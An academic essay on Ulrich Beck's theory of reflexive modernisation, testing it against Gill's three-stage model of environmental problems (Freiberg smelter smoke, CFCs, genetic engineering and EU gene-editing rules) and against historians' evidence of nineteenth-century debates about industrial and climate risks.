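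Giddens's account begins with the warning. Once the heart patients have stopped taking the drug, the remaining users have 3 heart attacks per thousand. Anyone who compares this with the old normal rate of 5 will conclude that the drug protects the heart, although it still raises its users' risk from 2.5 to 3. The drug is the same, but doctors read the statistics and changed who takes it, so the old statistics no longer describe the users. The doctors' response can also have side effects. If the older painkiller causes four additional serious stomach bleeds per thousand patients, the 200,000 heart patients avoid 600 heart attacks a year but have 800 more bleeds. Giddens can explain all of this, but his concept of reflexivity does not cover the harm done in the years before the comparison.

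Lash would ask who hears the warning. If one heart patient in ten misses it, perhaps because he takes tablets left over from a relative, about 60 people a year will have a heart attack they would have avoided had they been better informed. Lash would also notice that a television interview with a widow moves more people than a table of rates, and that patients who meet online may form a community of the kind he described. Yet even if all 800,000 patients who stay on the drug have read the warning, the drug will still cause 400 of them a year to have a heart attack.

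Latour's account fits a change in the regulator's outlook. The agency might license later drugs only provisionally and monitor them for as long as people take them, because no trial can cover all the variation in patients' hearts and stomachs and in doctors' prescribing habits. But a regulator convinced that mastery is impossible may also stop asking what it could have controlled. A trial with 100,000 people in each group would have produced about 600 heart attacks in one group and 500 in the other, and would probably have revealed the effect in advance. It would have been very expensive, and whether it was worth the money depends on how much control it would have added.

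### How Beck's meaning gets lost

Later writers often keep Beck's name and examples but use Giddens's definition of reflexivity. INFLIBNET's university teaching module *Modernity, Risk and Reflexivity* says that Beck and Giddens both developed the concept to understand how individuals and society "scrutinise" themselves. This describes Giddens's view well, but a student who learns it as Beck's will think a risk society is one that is especially alert to its risks.

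Caetano's conflation of the two is more instructive, because she knows the difference. She studies personal reflexivity, meaning people's ability to think about themselves in relation to their circumstances. She quotes the passage in which Beck separates reflexivity from reflection, suspects that he means a reflex, and then says that he "never clarifies this ambiguity". The passage does clarify it, though Beck did not always keep to the distinction. She also criticises Beck, Giddens and Lash for letting reflexivity overlap with social change in their 1994 book. That is a sensible complaint for anyone studying how people deliberate, but it does not apply to Beck, because his reflexivity is itself a kind of social change.

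Some writers do distinguish reflection from reflexivity. In *Reflective and Reflexive Selfhood*, Harvey (2006) separates deliberate reasoning from the reflexivity built into everyday modern life, and argues that people still need deliberate reasoning to complement that reflexivity. But his subject is the self, so he does not cover the physical side effects that motivated Beck's distinction.

The definition a researcher chooses affects what she looks for. A sociologist who interviewed users of the painkiller in its second year on the market would have found people comparing prices, reading leaflets and discussing their stomachs with their doctors, but none who mentioned their hearts. She might have reported a high level of reflexivity. To study reflexivity in Beck's sense, she would have needed the medical records and a reason to compare them.

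## Smelter smoke, CFCs and genetic engineering compared

Van den Daele, who had criticised Beck's argument about insurance, also asked whether the theory of reflexive modernisation could clearly distinguish old from new types or stages of society. In *Reflexive Modernisierung und technisch-industriell erzeugte Umweltprobleme*, Gill tried to do this for environmental problems with a three-stage model. In the first stage, people consider near effects, in the second, distant effects, and in the third, the possibility that they have missed something altogether.

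At each stage, an industry's physical effect leads to a dispute and then to a decision, usually for a technical remedy. The remedy moves the effect out of sight or creates a new one, and the cycle starts again with a wider scope. Gill illustrates the stages with silver smelters, CFCs and genetic engineering.

### Smoke over Freiberg

Freiberg in Saxony had produced silver since the twelfth century. In the mid-nineteenth century its smelters built new furnaces and switched from wood to coal. Output and sulphur dioxide in the air both rose steeply. In *Geschichte hat Natur!*, a collection of teaching materials with sources from the period, Munzert and Ramm (2023) date the first petition for compensation to about a year after the new works opened.

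The Saxon state owned both the smelters and forests that the smoke damaged, so one state department complained about another. The forest administration once forced a large plant to close temporarily. Between 1850 and 1870 the smoke problem came before both chambers of parliament seven times.

Gill calls the dispute over smelter smoke the first in Germany in which experts from different fields opposed each other, with mining on one side and farming and forestry on the other. In 1850 the agricultural scientist Julius Adolph Stöckhardt described fruit trees that had lost nearly all their leaves and young grain whose tips turned red, then yellow, then white. He distinguished acid gases, which harm a plant on contact, from metal fumes, which slowly poison the soil.

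Twenty years later the smelting authority hired Moritz Freytag, the first agricultural chemist to side clearly with the smelters. Freytag left out chronic damage and damage that was not yet visible, although many residents had reported both. He used maize and bean plants to find the concentration that caused acute harm. All his soil samples were below it, so he cleared the smelters of blame. His threshold rested on the same assumption as many modern limits, that anything below the limit is harmless.

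The residents were less easily satisfied. In the parliamentary session of 1863–64, a landowner named Ernst Louis Butze and four neighbours complained that they had sued to have the new furnaces and a tall chimney removed, and had lost in all three courts. They could still sue for damages, but would have to do so every year. Representatives of ten villages, supported by a local pastor and others, added that the government's expensive remedies, including the chimney, had not worked, and that compensation covered barely half of their losses. They asked for an impartial commission to assess the damage, with equal numbers of members chosen by them and by the government.

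German History in Documents and Images' *Yearly Sums Paid to Those Claiming Damages from Air Pollution near Freiberg* reproduces the accounts. The state paid 4,884 thaler in 1855, 14,383 in 1864 and 9,181 in 1867. Including supplementary payments, it paid 136,639 thaler over the thirteen years. The sums reflect the damage the state acknowledged, which may differ from the actual damage. They could rise because of thicker smoke, better organised farmers or a more generous assessor. A parliamentary commission had divided the area into four damage zones, and payments depended on how close a claimant lived to the works. The system thus had the limited horizon that Gill considers typical of this stage.

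The best-known remedy was a taller chimney. According to Montanregion Erzgebirge, the Halsbrücke works built one 140 metres high in 1888–89, long considered the highest industrial chimney in the world. *200-Meter Smokestack at the Halsbrücker Smelting Works Near Freiberg* (German History in Documents and Images), which overstates the height, explains that the chimney took the smoke higher and slightly farther from the people claiming damages.

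By a rule of thumb in air-pollution engineering, the highest concentration at ground level is roughly inversely proportional to the square of the chimney's height. One of Freiberg's earlier chimneys was 60 metres high. A 140-metre chimney would cut the peak to less than a fifth, because (60/140)² is about 0.18, but the same amount of sulphur would still come down somewhere. If output then rose five and a half times, the worst-affected field would be exposed to the original concentration again, and the land beyond it would receive five and a half times as much sulphur as before. Gill writes more generally that growing production kept overtaking the solutions.

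Gill adds that employers strengthened the unwritten bargain of "dirt for work" with company housing and secure jobs, so that a whole region came to see itself as sharing one fate. The farmers and foresters, who gained little from the works, were the ones who protested.

Gill also uses near effects to correct Beck's claim that smog is democratic. Smoke near its source falls mainly on poorer people, because the better-off live elsewhere and can usually prevent a noisy or dirty plant from opening next door. The effects become unavoidable for everyone only when tall chimneys and worldwide trade spread them everywhere. Gill thinks that governments could respond more fully once elites were affected too.

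Stöckhardt described the slow poisoning of Freiberg's soil in 1850, and Butze's group complained that the compensation ignored it, but the authorities refused to count it. The soil still contains high levels of lead, arsenic and cadmium, partly from the ore itself and from mining. The Freiberg evidence complicates Gill's claim that people at this first stage were more likely to notice accidents and acute damage than slow poisoning. At least in Freiberg, this stage differs from later ones more in which harms officials were prepared to act on than in which harms people could perceive.

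### A gas that seemed safe

Refrigerators once used ammonia, which is poisonous and injured people when it leaked. CFCs replaced it because they hardly react with anything, which made them perfectly safe by the standards of the time. Gill points out the irony that the same property made them dangerous. Because CFCs hardly react near the ground, they stay in the air long enough to reach the stratosphere, which contains most of the ozone.

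In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out what would happen there. Strong ultraviolet light splits the CFC molecule and releases a chlorine atom. The chlorine (Cl) takes an oxygen atom from ozone (O₃) and then gives it up to a free oxygen atom:

Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂
ClO + O → Cl + O₂

Chlorine destroys ozone without being used up, so a single atom can destroy many thousands of molecules. With less ozone, more ultraviolet light reaches the ground, where it causes skin cancer and damages crops.

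Nobody had yet observed any damage, but consumers soon boycotted spray cans that used CFCs as a propellant, and DuPont, the largest manufacturer, began to look for substitutes. Gill attributes the quick response to the fact that people had recently come to think of the Earth as a single ecological system that needed protection. In 1985 British scientists reported that the ozone over Antarctica was thinning drastically every spring. Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987, and it came into force in January 1989.

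For Gill, the main feature of this stage is that governments can act before scientists agree, provided somebody has proposed a specific hypothesis linking one cause to one harm. The CFC case fits, though less neatly than he suggests. He describes the treaty as a 1989 agreement to end CFC production worldwide, but the 1987 text only required industrial countries to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century, and governments did not agree to a complete phase-out until 1990. When delegates signed in Montreal, research aircraft were still collecting the measurements over Antarctica that would identify chlorine as the cause. Governments were therefore acting under uncertainty when they agreed to halve CFC use, but most of the doubt had gone by the time they agreed to the phase-out.

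Gill adds two conditions for success: the technical and economic obstacles must not be too high, and the parties must be able to see their interests as compatible. DuPont's substitutes helped with both. In the carbon dioxide negotiations, where neither condition held, the complexity of the science allowed governments to justify any position between alarm and indifference.

The hypothesis has held up well. Ozone-depleting substances over Antarctica have fallen by about a third since their peak around 2000, relative to the level before the ozone hole, according to the UN weather agency's release *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*. According to the 2022 international assessment, ozone should return to its 1980 level under current policies by around 2066 over the Antarctic, by 2045 over the Arctic and by 2040 elsewhere. The executive summary of the next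 assessment has been published, and the full report is due at the end of this year, according to the US atmospheric agency NOAA's page *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026).

The ozone trend is hard to judge from single years. The greatest ozone deficit of 2025 was 36.7 million tonnes, compared with an average of 50.1 million for 1990–2010 (WMO, 2026). In 2026 the hole was the largest in a decade and covered 10.5 million square miles at its peak (ABC News, *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade*, 2026). NOAA (2026) attributes this to the weather and considers the recovery still on track. A greater worry is that ozone-depleting chemicals used as raw materials in factories, together with debris from space, could delay the recovery by up to a decade, according to researchers cited in Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026).

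The remedy also moved the problem, as Gill would expect. Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which replaced CFCs in many uses, do not deplete the ozone layer but are strong greenhouse gases. Over a century, a kilogram of the common refrigerant HFC-134a warms the climate roughly 1,500 times as much as a kilogram of carbon dioxide. In 2016 governments therefore extended the Montreal Protocol to HFCs through the Kigali Amendment. WMO counts 164 parties to the amendment and expects it to avoid up to 0.5 °C of warming by the end of the century.

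However, this shift made the problem smaller. CFC-12, the gas that HFC-134a replaced in car air conditioners and refrigerators, warms the climate about eight times as much per kilogram. Chemists also knew about the warming effect of HFCs when the gases came into wide use, so HFCs are a poor example of Gill's claim that remedies of this stage pass the problem on to what people do not yet know.

The successors to CFCs fit better. Newer refrigerants such as HFO-1234yf break down within a couple of weeks, so they would pass the test of how long a chemical lasts. But HFO-1234yf breaks down into trifluoroacetic acid, which lasts almost indefinitely and collects in water. Scientists still disagree about how harmful that is.

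### Rules before any harm

Some of the early doubts about genetic engineering came from scientists who were developing it. Industrial countries regulated it step by step, from the laboratory to limited field trials to the market. A developer needs a permit for each step and must base each application on the results of the previous step. The authorities may stop development if there are signs of harm.

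Officials could not just follow the current state of science, as they do in ordinary environmental law, because developers had to add to it as they went along. Gill links this to a new attitude to knowledge in general. He quotes Germany's constitutional court, which described the state of science as a possible error that nobody had yet refuted, in a case about a nuclear reactor at Kalkar. Medicines went through a similar but smaller change after the thalidomide scandal.

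The steps were supposed to bring certainty, but each one raised further questions. Suppose, for example, that a company develops oilseed rape that survives a weedkiller. The plants grow normally in the greenhouse. In a field trial, the company surrounds the plot with a wide strip of other crops, so the trial shows little about how far the pollen would travel without the strip. Once farmers grow the crop across a country, some pollen will reach wild relatives, and a few of their offspring may survive the weedkiller too. The field trial could not have settled whether that would happen, and even people who agree that it will may disagree about whether it matters. A farmer might see a weed that needs a different spray, while an ecologist might see an irreversible change to a wild species. A breeder might reply that conventionally bred crops can pass on the same trait.

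Gill lists the questions that an open-ended search cannot settle: which possible consequences are relevant, how far into the future to follow them, which comparisons with other organisms are permissible, and which changes count as harm. Scientists cannot answer the last question, and legislators cannot write precise criteria in advance because they would need the experience that the search is meant to provide. Officials, company representatives and environmentalists all admitted the difficulty. Almost every approval for the European market was contentious, and governments settled each by vote.

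When Gill wrote, the EU was revising its rules to make approvals temporary and require monitoring after sale. He concluded that the strategy of moving problems elsewhere was over, since the law now openly treated introducing a technology as a continuing experiment.

Voting settled less than Beck expected. In the following years, national governments regularly failed to reach the required majority for or against a modified crop, so the European Commission had to decide alone. In 2015 the EU allowed governments to ban cultivation on their own territory, and more than half did. The feared harms to health did not appear. In 2016 a committee of the US National Academies of Sciences reviewed the research and found no substantiated evidence that approved modified crops were riskier to eat than conventional ones.

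### Gene-edited plants

Gene editing tools such as CRISPR cut DNA at a chosen place. They revived the dispute because the resulting change may be one that sunlight or a breeder could have caused. In 2018 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that plants edited this way were legally genetically modified organisms, so they had to go through the full procedure.

That will change under a regulation that the European Commission proposed in 2023 and Parliament and the member states adopted on 17 June 2026. It came into force on 16 July 2026 but will apply only from 17 July 2028, so the existing rules continue until then.

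The regulation divides the plants into two categories. According to Europe Sun's *EP adopts new genomic techniques for plants to boost innovation*, a reprint of Parliament's press release, category 1 covers plants with a limited number and type of changes, which conventional breeding could also have produced. Once the authorities confirm that a plant qualifies, they will treat it like any other plant. Category 2 covers plants with larger or more complex changes, which still need a risk assessment and an authorisation. At Parliament's request, plants that tolerate weedkillers or produce insecticides cannot enter category 1, however small the genetic change.

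The regulation has critics on both sides. Some opponents, quoted in EUbusiness' *New GMOs* (2026), accuse Parliament of failing to protect farmers, consumers and breeders. The limitations listed in *Update on Gene Editing in Agriculture in the EU* (Regnault-Roger, Thibier and Pezzotti, 2026) include the exclusions from category 1, the rules for organic farming, concerns about patents, and the lack of a similar route for farm animals and microorganisms.

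In Gill's scheme, category 1 is a step back from the third stage. Officials will compare an edited plant's genes with a list of criteria instead of asking what the plant might do, and will treat a plant that a breeder could have produced as being as safe as one that a breeder did produce. This settles by legislation one of Gill's open questions, about which comparisons are permissible. The exclusion of weedkiller tolerance settles another, about what counts as harm. Breeders can obtain that trait by conventional methods, so the reason for excluding it must be farming practice and politics, not genetics.

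A step back is not necessarily a mistake, because Gill's definition of reflection includes rejecting a complaint for good reasons, and decades of experience with modified crops are a good reason to worry less. However, an unexpected effect would be harder to trace. If shops do not label food from category 1 plants, nobody can compare people who eat it with people who do not, as the researchers in the painkiller example compared users with non-users. Effects of conventionally bred varieties are hard to trace for the same reason, and few people have ever demanded labels for those.

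### Types, not periods

Gill says that his model is a set of types, not a history, although the three cases follow one another in time. He thinks that near effects dominated in the industrial regions at least until the middle of the twentieth century and still do in less developed ones. In his view, the second stage has been observable since the 1960s and the third since the 1980s. All three stages can exist side by side, and a society can reach a stage only partly or fall back to an earlier one.

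| | Near effects | Distant effects | Non-knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gill's case | Freiberg smelters | CFCs | Genetic engineering |
| Physical effect | Smoke damages crops, trees and livestock | Chlorine destroys ozone | None known at the start |
| Who raised it | Farmers, foresters, a local pastor | Chemists, then consumers | Scientists in the field, then environmental groups |
| What decisions rest on | Practical certainty about the cause | A specific hypothesis | Political compromises that can be reversed |
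| What was done | Compensation, limits, filters, taller chimneys | Substitutes and an international phase-out | Step-by-step permits and monitoring |
| Where the problem went | To other places | To later, partly unknown effects | Into continuing public dispute |

Freiberg shows how long the first stage can last. An archive file listed on Archivportal-D, *Schäden durch Abgase der Staatlichen Sächsischen Hüttenwerke bei Freiberg*, covers complaints about the smelters' fumes from 1935 to 1944, including a dispute between a beekeepers' association and the state of Saxony. The chimney meant to end such complaints was then about fifty years old. Gill also saw the old bargain of accepting pollution in return for jobs come back in the 1990s, when German politicians warned that environmental rules would drive industry abroad.

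### Difficulties without a break

Gill thinks that science, law, the economy and national politics can deal with near effects. He thinks distant effects and non-knowledge cause them fundamental difficulties, and he knows of no reform that would remove these. Scientists produce new uncertainty along with new knowledge. Lawmakers can specify how officials should decide, but not what they should decide. Companies cope best because ecological uncertainty is one more uncertainty for them, which raises costs but also opens markets.

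All of them pass the hardest questions on to politicians, who also have difficulty answering them. A small group might discuss a problem until everyone accepts the result, and could even choose its own members and agenda. But if the possible effects have no clear limits, there is no clear limit to who should take part. For effects that cross borders, governments have to rely on international negotiations, in which national interests usually prevail over shared values.

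But none of these institutions was giving way, so Gill considered talk of an epochal break exaggerated, at least for the time being. He accepted that open discussion of uncertainty had become much more common since about the 1970s. But he doubted that anybody could build a new social order on non-knowledge alone, because an order needs some positive principle.

Gill also found a contradiction in Beck's terms. Beck characterised the first modernity by "either-or" and the second by "and", meaning that things once kept apart now exist together. Gill argued that anyone who takes the "and" seriously cannot also claim that one epoch has ended and another begun, since that is an "either-or". He preferred to distinguish three kinds of conflict that now occur at the same time. In the first, both sides are certain and contradict each other, as Stöckhardt and Freytag did. In the second, one side admits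 uncertainty and the other denies it. In the third, both admit it but draw different conclusions, as when two governments read the same file on a modified crop and vote against each other.

The history of gene editing since then supports his verdict. A court interpreted a directive, the Commission proposed a new law, and Parliament and the governments passed it after almost three years of negotiation. People still disagree about the result, but the institutions of the first modernity produced it in their usual way.

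### What three cases can support

Gill uses one case for each stage, so every difference between his stages is also a difference between smoke, a gas and living organisms. People can see smoke but not CFCs, and modified plants, unlike either, can reproduce. Perhaps regulators were so cautious about genetic engineering because of the technology itself, and would have been just as cautious in 1900.

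Other cases fit Gill's model less well. In 1925 the US Surgeon General called a conference on leaded petrol, where physicians warned that exhaust fumes could slowly poison whole city populations. Industry representatives replied that nobody had proved any harm, and sales, which had stopped during the dispute, resumed the following year. The physicians were arguing about a distant effect some forty years before Gill's second stage, while the officials wanted the kind of proof typical of his first. Gill could explain this by saying that the United States had only partly reached the second stage. If societies can mix the stages, reach them incompletely and fall back, however, almost any history will fit the model, so he has not dispelled the suspicion that it is an empty formula.

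The difficulty extends beyond Gill's article. Böschen, Kratzer and May (2006), in *Nebenfolgen*, write that the theory of reflexive modernisation uses the idea of side effects inconsistently and that its critics still have no precise, empirically tested definition to argue with. A better test of Gill's stages would start from a list of technologies chosen without regard to what became of them, such as every major group of chemicals that industry introduced in certain decades. Researchers would then record who first pointed out an effect, what proof the authorities required and what replaced the substance. Gill's model would be weakened if decisions based on unproven hypotheses were as common before 1960 as after.

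His claim that remedies move problems on is easier to test, because one can follow a single purpose, such as refrigeration, over time. Ammonia poisoned people nearby, CFCs damaged the ozone layer, HFCs warm the climate, and the newest gases leave a persistent acid in the water. Each remedy did bring a new problem, but people no longer die from leaking refrigerators in their kitchens, and the ozone layer is recovering. Something similar happened with sulphur from smelters. The plants at Freiberg already included a sulphuric acid factory, which the petitioners also wanted removed, and modern smelters turn most of their sulphur dioxide into acid they can sell. Gill's model does not allow for a remedy that makes the problem smaller each time it moves it.

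## Is self-confrontation new?

Farmers and foresters around Freiberg were in disputes over the side effects of industry in the 1850s, more than a century before Beck's second modernity. Gill concludes in *Reflexive Modernisierung und technisch-industriell erzeugte Umweltprobleme* that both reflexivity and reflection existed in the nineteenth century, though they were more local and concerned single cases. Industrial society's confrontation with its own side effects is therefore not enough to support Beck's claim that second modernity marks a break.

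From the 1990s, sociologists challenged Beck on whether self-confrontation was new, and historians later went further. They found that people in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries had discussed technological risks in terms Beck thought were new, and had often lost the argument to opponents who fully understood their warnings. This is a problem for his claim that self-confrontation is both new and unseen.

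### Objections from sociologists

Van den Daele argued in 1995 that modern societies can absorb the ecological crisis much as they absorbed class conflict. Marx expected the conflict between workers and owners to destroy industrial capitalism, but governments legalised unions, employers learned to bargain with them, and the conflict continued within rules. Environment ministries, emission permits and green parties may be containing conflict over pollution in the same way.

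According to Gill, Beck answers that class conflict had stable sides, so unions could speak for workers. But ecological hazards affect different people each time, including the decision-makers in their private lives, so no organisation can represent the victims permanently. Gill adds that class conflict is losing its clear sides too, which weakens the contrast. Unions in rich countries compete with unions in poor ones, and workers whose pension funds own shares are indirectly shareholders. So far van den Daele's expectation has held up well for the ozone layer and much less well for carbon dioxide.

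Habermas accepted most of the changes that Beck's research centre had documented, including weaker national borders and the breakdown of the division of labour between men and women. He named three modern principles that persisted through them: people take up traditions critically, base solidarity on equality, and learn to shape their own lives. Beck and Lau accepted his reading, so the break they claim concerns only institutions.

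Modern principles were dissolving institutions long before 1970. Equality before the law, for example, helped end serfdom in Prussia in 1810. Beck could reply that serfdom was older than modernity, while the housewife was a role the middle classes created in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. On this view, modernisation has only now begun to dissolve its own creations.

The history of the welfare state counts against this reply. Nineteenth-century liberals had turned work into a contract between free individuals, an arrangement as modern as the role of housewife. To get compensation, injured workers usually had to prove in court that their employer was at fault, but in accidents with machinery often nobody was. Germany's accident insurance law of 1884 dropped the question of blame and made employers pay into common funds. Industry had created a problem that the established distinction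 between guilt and bad luck could not settle, so the law meets Beck and Lau's criterion for reflexive modernisation.

Münch allows for this change by dividing history into three modernities: liberal capitalism under the rule of law, the democratic welfare state, and a third that has to deal with the ecological crisis and global capitalism. Beck and Lau treat the first two as one period and say that the third largely matches their second modernity, so part of the disagreement is only about labels. But Münch also thought that the rise of the welfare state offers lessons for dealing with the ecological crisis. Beck and Lau answered that its methods depended on reliable calculation, trusted science and strong nation states, and that these no longer suffice.

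Beck later played down the contrast. In *Revisiting Risk Society*, Culver, Egner and colleagues (2011) report a conversation in Munich in which he said that people in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries had debates "similar to today's discussions on the environment". His example was the claim that an injured factory worker must have made a mistake and was therefore responsible.

### How uncertainty became certainty again

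Münch objected that modern people had always been reflective. Beck and Lau replied that earlier institutions could turn the uncertainty caused by side effects back into certainty, and they describe four ways. Institutions could treat an exception as a leftover that would soon disappear, as they did with the craft trades, which survived alongside the big factories and sometimes grew. They could leave the problem to future science, as when people accepted that doctors could not yet fully justify what they did. They could declare a social arrangement natural, such as the different roles of men and women. Or the state could make one version binding by law.

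The definition of death shows what Beck and Lau think has changed. Doctors have long disagreed about when a person is dead, but they used to assume that research would eventually give a single answer. Medicine now uses more than one definition, such as heart death and brain death, and practical needs like those of transplant surgery help decide which one applies. Similarly, stepfamilies and illegitimate children were common in feudal Europe, but according to Beck and Lau, the law's recognition of such families as normal is new.

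Recognition is a better criterion than self-confrontation because one can look up its date. Germany gave children born outside marriage equal inheritance rights in 1998 and opened marriage to same-sex couples in 2017. But a parliament that recognises a new kind of family does so knowingly, after a debate. Beck and Lau told Münch that reflexivity was the point, yet they date the new epoch by acts of reflection. They could say that the law only records an unplanned change that had already happened. But then the change may be much older than the law, and the law's date does not show when second modernity began.

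### Technological risk in nineteenth-century France

In *Beck Back in the Nineteenth Century*, the French historian Jean-Baptiste Fressoz (2007) searched the past for the features by which Beck had defined the new risks and found nearly all of them. The article appeared in a special issue of the journal *History and Technology* that put the idea of risk society in historical context. Boudia and Jas (2007) introduced the issue in *Risk and "Risk Society" in Historical Perspective*.

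In 1823 Parisians were already arguing about a risk too large to insure, a kind of risk that Beck thought was new. The dispute was over a gasholder of 200,000 cubic feet, ten times the size of the largest in London. Its opponents imagined the whole city in ruins and pointed out that insurers would cover neither the gasholder nor the houses around it. Members of the Academy of Sciences, some of whom had invested in gas lighting, admitted that an explosion would be disastrous for the neighbourhood but called it practically impossible. The government allowed the gasholder under strict technical rules. In an essay for La Vie des idées (2011), Fressoz suggests that Beck missed such cases because he relied on Ewald's history of insurance against accidents at work and treated those accidents as typical of all industrial risks.

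Companies were already using society as a laboratory for their technologies in the nineteenth century, although Beck also thought this was new. Early in that century, the chemist Humphry Davy told a British parliamentary inquiry that small experiments could not give "perfect confidence" about gasworks 100,000 times larger. Steam boilers sometimes exploded while their pressure was falling, and nobody knew why. French engineers therefore registered every boiler, inspected it each year and investigated each explosion, so that the whole industry served as their experiment.

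A railway accident in 1842 even produced a case of organised irresponsibility. On 8 May a locomotive's axle broke on the line between Paris and Versailles, and dozens of passengers died. The Academy of Sciences considered rust, magnetism, a change in the structure of the iron, and tiny cracks caused by vibration as possible causes. The last is close to what engineers now call metal fatigue. At the trial the experts contradicted one another so much that the prosecution could not prove anyone's guilt, and the victims received no compensation.

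Past hazards were also not always as easy to notice as the stench of the Thames, Beck's example of an old danger. In 1829 the doctors and chemists who advised the Paris police on public health justified their new journal by pointing to industrial dangers that lay people could not perceive. In the 1860s the popular medical writer François-Vincent Raspail warned that food contained doses of arsenic, lead and mercury too small for official chemists to detect. He advised readers to try different diets and see how their bodies reacted.

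Around Marseilles, acid fumes from alkali factories ruined orchards and vineyards for miles. In 1816 farmers threatened to burn the factories down, and the prefect jailed the leaders. The farmers then went to court, and in the 1820s about a tenth of all civil cases in Marseilles and Aix were against chemical manufacturers. The town of Istres split into a landowners' party and a factory party, each with its own church, fountain and festivals. The workers sided with their employers, so the conflict over risk cut across the conflict between classes, as Beck thought such conflicts would in his own time. But the two sides were stable for a long time, contrary to his answer to van den Daele.

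In 1826 the court in Aix accepted that landowners could suffer moral damage from a ruined landscape, and some received up to 80,000 francs. Pollution became so expensive that one manufacturer drew his fumes through half-mile tunnels in the chalk hills, where the rock absorbed the acid. The acid ate away the tunnels, so they had to be rebuilt every two years. The practice lasted only as long as the neighbours kept suing, and where they sued less, the factories went on polluting. For a time, these courts successfully used ordinary civil law to confront a side effect of industry.

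### Climate change before global warming

Beck's best examples cross borders and affect future generations. *Modernity's Frail Climate* (Locher and Fressoz, 2012) shows that educated Europeans worried about human effects on the climate from the eighteenth century onwards. A 2021 review in La Vie des idées of a later book by the two historians traces such ideas back to the first colonial settlements of the fifteenth and sixteenth centuries.

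In 1778 the naturalist Buffon was still optimistic that people could set the temperature that suited them best. The pharmacist Cadet de Vaux blamed the drought of 1800 on people who had altered the earth's surface by cutting down forests. In April 1821 the French interior minister asked every prefect to report on the colder weather, sudden changes of season and storms, which he attributed partly to deforestation. When a deputy proposed in 1836 to let landowners clear forests freely, the astronomer François Arago told parliament that the consequences might be catastrophic. He did not claim to be certain but thought the possibility deserved a serious inquiry, and parliament set one up.

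Two years later Arago had to admit that science could not answer the question. It officially remained open, so Beck and Lau could cite it as a problem left to future science. But after severe floods in 1855 and 1856, politicians agreed that deforestation was to blame, and in 1860 they passed a law on replanting the mountains. They acted without the certainty that, according to Beck and Lau, institutions of the time could always restore.

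Eugène Huzar, a lawyer with some medical training, turned such worries into a general theory. In *La Fin du monde par la science* ("The End of the World through Science", 1855), he argued that scientists learn only from experience and so cannot foresee the distant effects of ever more powerful technologies. He wanted scientists to prove that an innovation was harmless before anyone used it, and a world council to license large projects. The book went through three editions by 1865. In an 1857 sequel, he predicted that factories and railways would emit billions of tonnes of carbon dioxide and might disturb the harmony of the world.

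Huzar also feared that coal mining would tilt the earth's axis, and someone who predicts many disasters will probably get some right, so his success here is weak evidence of foresight. Locher and Fressoz say that the climate change people feared in 1821 was mostly cooling caused by cutting down trees, not today's global warming. When the Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius calculated in 1896 that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would warm the earth by about 5°C, he was trying to explain the climates of the distant past. He wrote about warming from industrial emissions only later, in a 1908 book.

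Locher and Fressoz also describe how the earlier worry disappeared. Doctors who had blamed climate for disease began to look for germs. Geologists discovered ice ages on a scale that made human influence seem trivial. Sociologists and economists explained society without reference to the weather. Yet carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels grew roughly tenfold between 1850 and 1900, and threefold again by 1950. People became less inclined to think that they could change the climate just as they began to change it on a large scale. This history fits poorly with Beck's dating, because awareness did not simply grow. But it supports his argument that modernisation can hide its own effects, since progress in several sciences had helped to end the worry.

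### Were the dangers unseen or overridden?

In *Modernity and the Climate Crisis*, an excerpt from the book *Happy Apocalypse*, Fressoz (2024) argues that past societies damaged their environments knowingly. People considered the dangers and then found ways to live with them, a process Fressoz calls "reflexive disinhibition". Safety standards, permits and public inquiries helped by making decisions already taken look legitimate. Fressoz concludes that the story of modern societies only recently becoming aware of these dangers hides past conflicts and the people who won them.

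The gasholder fits this account well, as does the railway company's defence in 1842, when its lawyers said that progress required heroic sacrifices. Smallpox vaccination is a harder case. In 1802 the Berlin doctor Marcus Herz wanted doctors to stop vaccinating for eight or ten years and observe the people already treated. They might then vaccinate another 100,000 people, and everyone else only if the method still seemed safe after a generation. Smallpox was killing tens of thousands of people a year in France alone, so several hundred thousand people could have died during the first pause.

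Some of the critics' warnings were nonetheless correct. Dr Vaumes said that vaccination could transmit syphilis, which the official vaccine committee denied. Doctors took the material for each vaccination from the arm of the last child vaccinated, and in 1861 they infected dozens of children with syphilis this way at Rivalta in Italy. Other warnings were wrong, such as Hector Carnot's claim in 1849 that vaccination had shortened adult lives. A few years later the statistician Bertillon showed that Carnot had misused the mortality tables. Officials who overrode a warning had not necessarily seen the harm, because they had to judge the warnings without knowing which were true.

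Historians who study controversies will also tend to find that people foresaw harms, because disputes leave petitions, pamphlets and court files, and unsuspected dangers don't. CFCs, for example, caused no public dispute in 1930. The French archives can therefore show that people knew about many harms, but not what share of all harms they knew about.

### What survives

Beck's distinction holds up well in the debate. Locher and Fressoz use "environmental reflexivity" for the ways people in past societies thought about their effects on nature, which Beck called reflection from 1993 on. The decades around 1900, when such thinking declined while those effects grew, are hard to describe without his distinction. Steiner (2015), in *Nebenfolgen in der Geschichte*, a book for which Beck wrote the preface, uses historical examples to show how contemporaries and later historians explained change by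 its unintended consequences. People have thus long thought about side effects, and this thinking can be studied separately from the side effects themselves.

The mechanism still holds in a weaker form. "Unseen" is wrong for the alkali fumes and misleading for the gasholder, since everyone involved knew that gas could explode. Beck's idea of organised irresponsibility describes these cases better because it assumes that people know about the harm. Unseen effects remain important where a substance was new or, like carbon dioxide, seemed harmless. The theory therefore needs both explanations, but Beck's phrase about leaving by the back stairs covers only unseen effects.

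The dating is the weakest part of Beck's argument. Beck and Lau put the peak of first modernity in the 1960s, when institutions supposedly still treated hazards as manageable exceptions. The historian Lawrence Culver, a participant in the Munich conversation, objects that during the Cold War many people expected civilisation to end at any moment. Beck could answer that nuclear war would be an intended act, not a side effect. But fallout from weapons tests was a side effect, invisible and worldwide, and it put radioactive strontium into milk and children's teeth. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain banned tests in the atmosphere, partly because of the fallout.

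Self-confrontation can be dated more clearly by its physical scale than by institutions. The air contained about 280 parts per million of carbon dioxide before industrialisation, 311 in 1950 and about 430 today, so nearly four fifths of the increase has come since 1950. Yet this acceleration took place within industrial society and began when the institutions of first modernity were at their strongest.

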